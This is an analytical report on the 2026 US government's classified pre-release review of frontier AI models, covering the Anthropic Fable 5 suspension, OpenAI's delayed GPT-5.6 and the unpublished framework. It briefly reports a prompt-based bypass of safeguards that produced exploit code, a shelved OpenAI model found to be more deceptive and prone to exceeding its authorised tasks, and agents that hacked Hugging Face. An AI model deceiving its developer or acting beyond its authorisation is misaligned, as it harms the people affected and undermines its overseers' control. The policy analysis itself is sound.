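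*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to publish the evidence, and giving public bodies the power to check it. The checking will take time to build up. California has also passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but their registry need not be fully running until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). Belfield suggests monitoring training runs by having the largest data centres send auditors anonymised reports of chip use, backed up by inspections. That would help to enforce a compute threshold but wouldn't stop the threshold from going out of date.

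An audit also comes too late to recover missing chips or copied model weights, so it works only by deterring people who have something to lose. A front company with an empty office has no assets to fine. The penalty therefore has to fall on the exporter, which then has a good reason to visit the office before shipping.

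## How model developers acted under an unpublished review

In June 2026 the US government set up a review of advanced AI models whose criteria are classified, so developers can't design a model to fall just short of its limits. Within four weeks officials had interrupted one company's release and slowed another's. Developers can legally decline the review, but it is still the nearest thing to a test of discretionary licensing for models, because they can't predict which models officials will want to examine or what they will object to.

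### From ninety days to thirty

Developers were sharing models with officials before the White House had a written policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Some early sharing would therefore have happened without the executive order that followed, although fear of regulation was already one motive.

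President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could release it to other partners, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. The only other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

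The table shows what each period would cost the developer in the earlier example if the review delayed the model's launch but not its replacement. The model costs $100 million to train and earns $150 million evenly over one year.

| Length of review | Income lost ($ million) | Profit left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| 14 days | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| 30 days | 12.3 | 37.7 |
| 90 days | 37.0 | 13.0 |

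The cut from 90 days to 30 is worth about $25 million to this developer. It made the review less strict but no more predictable, because the criteria stayed classified.

Under the published White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer and officials can choose together which trusted partners receive the model after the government's 30-day period. The order sets no limit on the time between that early release and a public launch, so a developer that follows every step could wait more than 30 days to launch. It also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

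Lawyers suggested that developers plan for the review anyway. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that they might not know in advance whether a model met the threshold. A cautious developer might therefore set aside a month for a review that officials decide not to conduct.

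### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

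On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

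#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department had used national security export controls, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's statement cited only "national security authorities", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as withdrawing "the controls in the June 12 letter" and announcing that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which explains why the order covered Anthropic's own staff.

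Lutnick's wording suggests that officials had imposed a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as they did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The requirement rested on export law and was legally binding, unlike the review under Executive Order 14409. Anthropic would have struggled to foresee it, because in June 2026 BIS still treated the rental of computing power as outside the export regulations, and a customer who uses Claude over the internet never receives a copy of the model.

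Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A developer that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans.

#### Why officials acted

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

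Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company. It also reported that CAISI's researchers thought both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both statements are Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

If Anthropic is right, officials made a mistake that a published criterion could have prevented. They could have announced, for example, that they would act only if a bypass unlocked abilities that weaker models lacked. But officials may have had intelligence they couldn't share, in which case discretion worked as its supporters intend. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these explanations because the letter included no details of the government's concern.

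#### What Anthropic did to get the models back

On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress", and he noted its commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. He lifted the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order.

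Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It worked in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The change addressed what officials had complained about rather than any wider aim. If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic maintained, it made the product worse without making the world much safer.

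Anthropic's other commitments had more substance. It promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also responded to the discretionary review by starting to draft criteria, in the form of a common scale for rating bypasses, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings would depend on how much ability a bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic hoped the scale would lead to "systematic rules for the whole industry".

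### Early access for OpenAI and Google models

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Officials had to approve each partner individually, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day, 13 days after the limited release.

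Google's experience seems to have been easier. The company announced on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), which mentions no delay.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", so the company clearly agreed to it reluctantly. It is harder to show that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI had worked with government testers since 2024 and may have valued that relationship enough to accept a short delay.

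A simple calculation suggests what a developer must fear before a voluntary review is worth the wait. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that officials will suspend its model if it refuses the review, and a 10% chance if it takes part. Taking part costs 30 days of sales and lowers the chance of a suspension by 20 percentage points, so it pays only if a suspension would cost more than

30 / 0.2 = 150 days of sales.

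If the review takes only 13 days, as OpenAI's limited release did, the figure falls to 65 days, which is still far more than the 19 days Anthropic lost. Developers that take part must therefore either expect a suspension to do other damage, perhaps by driving customers to a rival, or want the government's goodwill for reasons unrelated to the model.

### A framework that few people have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the review, and in July developers were following a process that officials had not yet written down. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported on 2 July that the government was still negotiating release standards with developers. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote on 29 July that a final version could end weeks of uncertainty. It was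 still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether developers could really refuse.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented it to companies at a meeting the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Yet within two days, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present had agreed to it. Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the testing already under way, which may explain the quick agreement.

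The administration told the companies that it wouldn't publish the framework, so its contents are known only from people who heard about them. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national security risk", but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined either term. So even companies that attended the briefing might be unsure whether a given model was covered.

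Officials reportedly want to review models as close to launch as possible, so a developer can't save much time by submitting an early version while it finishes the product. The review therefore probably adds to the schedule. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review. Leading developers use their own models to write code and do research, so this could slow work on the next model as well as sales of the current one. The national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries reportedly lead the process jointly.

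#### Requests to publish it

On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. They argued that the government has "a fundamental responsibility" to explain how it reviews models (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House for its criteria and for the reasons behind the Anthropic order. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

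The administration did publish a separate agreement with the industry, which it called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The agreement relies on internal controls and independent audits, and six companies signed it on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

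In December the six companies accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

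These dates are public, so companies can plan around them. But each company sets its own internal standards, so it could meet the deadline with weak ones. A developer also can't tell from the commitments whether officials will object to its next model.

### Insiders, entrants and open models

Secret criteria favour developers that officials have briefed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, although Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August meeting. A developer that wasn't there can still ask the government whether its model is covered, but it may not know whom to ask because three officials are jointly in charge.

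The review disadvantages small firms, as supporters of published rules predict, because they have to guess what an undefined term means, while large developers can ask officials. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. If those firms stayed out, secrecy would also deprive the government of information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

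Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt for now. The exemption could help developers trying to catch up. If an open developer is 90 days behind the leaders and every leading model waits 30 days for review, the gap at launch shrinks to 60 days.

Some open developers nevertheless dislike the exemption. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A bank choosing an AI supplier might treat a completed federal review as a sign of quality, even if the review tested only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Neither effect has been measured, and which is larger probably depends on the customer. A start-up that wants the cheapest model has little reason to care about the review.

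The exemption also lets a company avoid review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release that officials can't reverse. The leading closed developers are unlikely to do this to save 30 days, because they earn their money by selling access, but a smaller company that was already undecided about publishing might. Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also exempt, and they are among the models that worry Washington most.

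Foreign customers have a stronger reason to look for substitutes. They lost access to Fable 5 without warning on the evening of Friday 12 June. No government can switch off an open model that a company has downloaded to its own computers, so they could cheaply keep one ready as a backup. Foreign developers may also be wary of the review. Ropes & Gray suggest that submitting a model to an American intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in a developer's home country.

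### Delays that developers chose

Developers chose some of the 2026 delays themselves. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

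| Model | What happened | Who decided | Delay to public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners from 9 June | Anthropic | Not a public release |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July | The Commerce Department, though Anthropic extended the suspension to Americans | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI gave it to partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
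| 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave officials access before release | Google | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved its October release | OpenAI | Indefinite |

OpenAI therefore imposed the longest delay on itself. Attributing that delay to the federal review would greatly exaggerate the review's effect on releases. OpenAI's stated reason also differs from the test in the executive order, which measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, not whether it obeys its developer.

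The two kinds of delay can overlap. A company that expects officials to object may hold a model back before they ask, then describe the decision as its own. A model that exceeds its authorised tasks could also hack someone, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face earlier in the year. To separate the causes, a researcher would need the company's release plan from before it heard from officials. Altman's statement provides this for GPT-5.6 by confirming that OpenAI had intended an open launch.

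### Is the review a licence in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that government officials now set the standards for new models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use them. He thinks the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Conner also describes a de facto licensing system in his Lawfare article, so that article is not independent support for his argument.

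Others have reached a similar view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's policy. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described it to Yicai as a system of soft compliance, in which a company can't really refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

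The administration says the review is voluntary. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, and White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The White House didn't answer when Semafor asked why the framework is secret.

The security argument for keeping the test itself secret is reasonable. Publishing the test could help developers train their models to fail it, and could show attackers which abilities worried the NSA most. The argument doesn't apply to the procedure, because officials could publish the deadline, the name of the office in charge and the way to challenge a decision without revealing anything about cyberattacks.

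Conner's evidence is strongest for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched once they agreed. The Anthropic case supports him less than he suggests. He describes the administration as punishing companies that don't comply with its requests, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The case shows that officials could stop a model even after its developer had cooperated. That gives developers a reason to fear officials, but it also makes cooperating look less useful as protection.

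A clearer test would be how officials treated a developer that declined the review and released a covered model anyway. None of the releases in the table fits that description. Until one does, neither the review's critics nor the administration can show whether refusal brings punishment.

Conner also worries that a president could show favouritism by secretly delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. The suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic had been in a legal dispute with the Defense Department since February. However, officials also slowed OpenAI's launch, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to disclosure and court review, much as some of the 2026 bills would.

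So far the review has been unpredictable but not very strict. Both interruptions ended within three weeks, while Nvidia waited more than half a year for its H200 licences. For the developer whose model earns $150 million in a year, a 19-day suspension would cost about $8 million and leave a profit of about $42 million, so it would still train the model. It would lose money only if the suspension lasted more than about 122 days. Anthropic's statement of 12 June gave no end date for the suspension, so a developer planning its next model couldn't rule out one that long.
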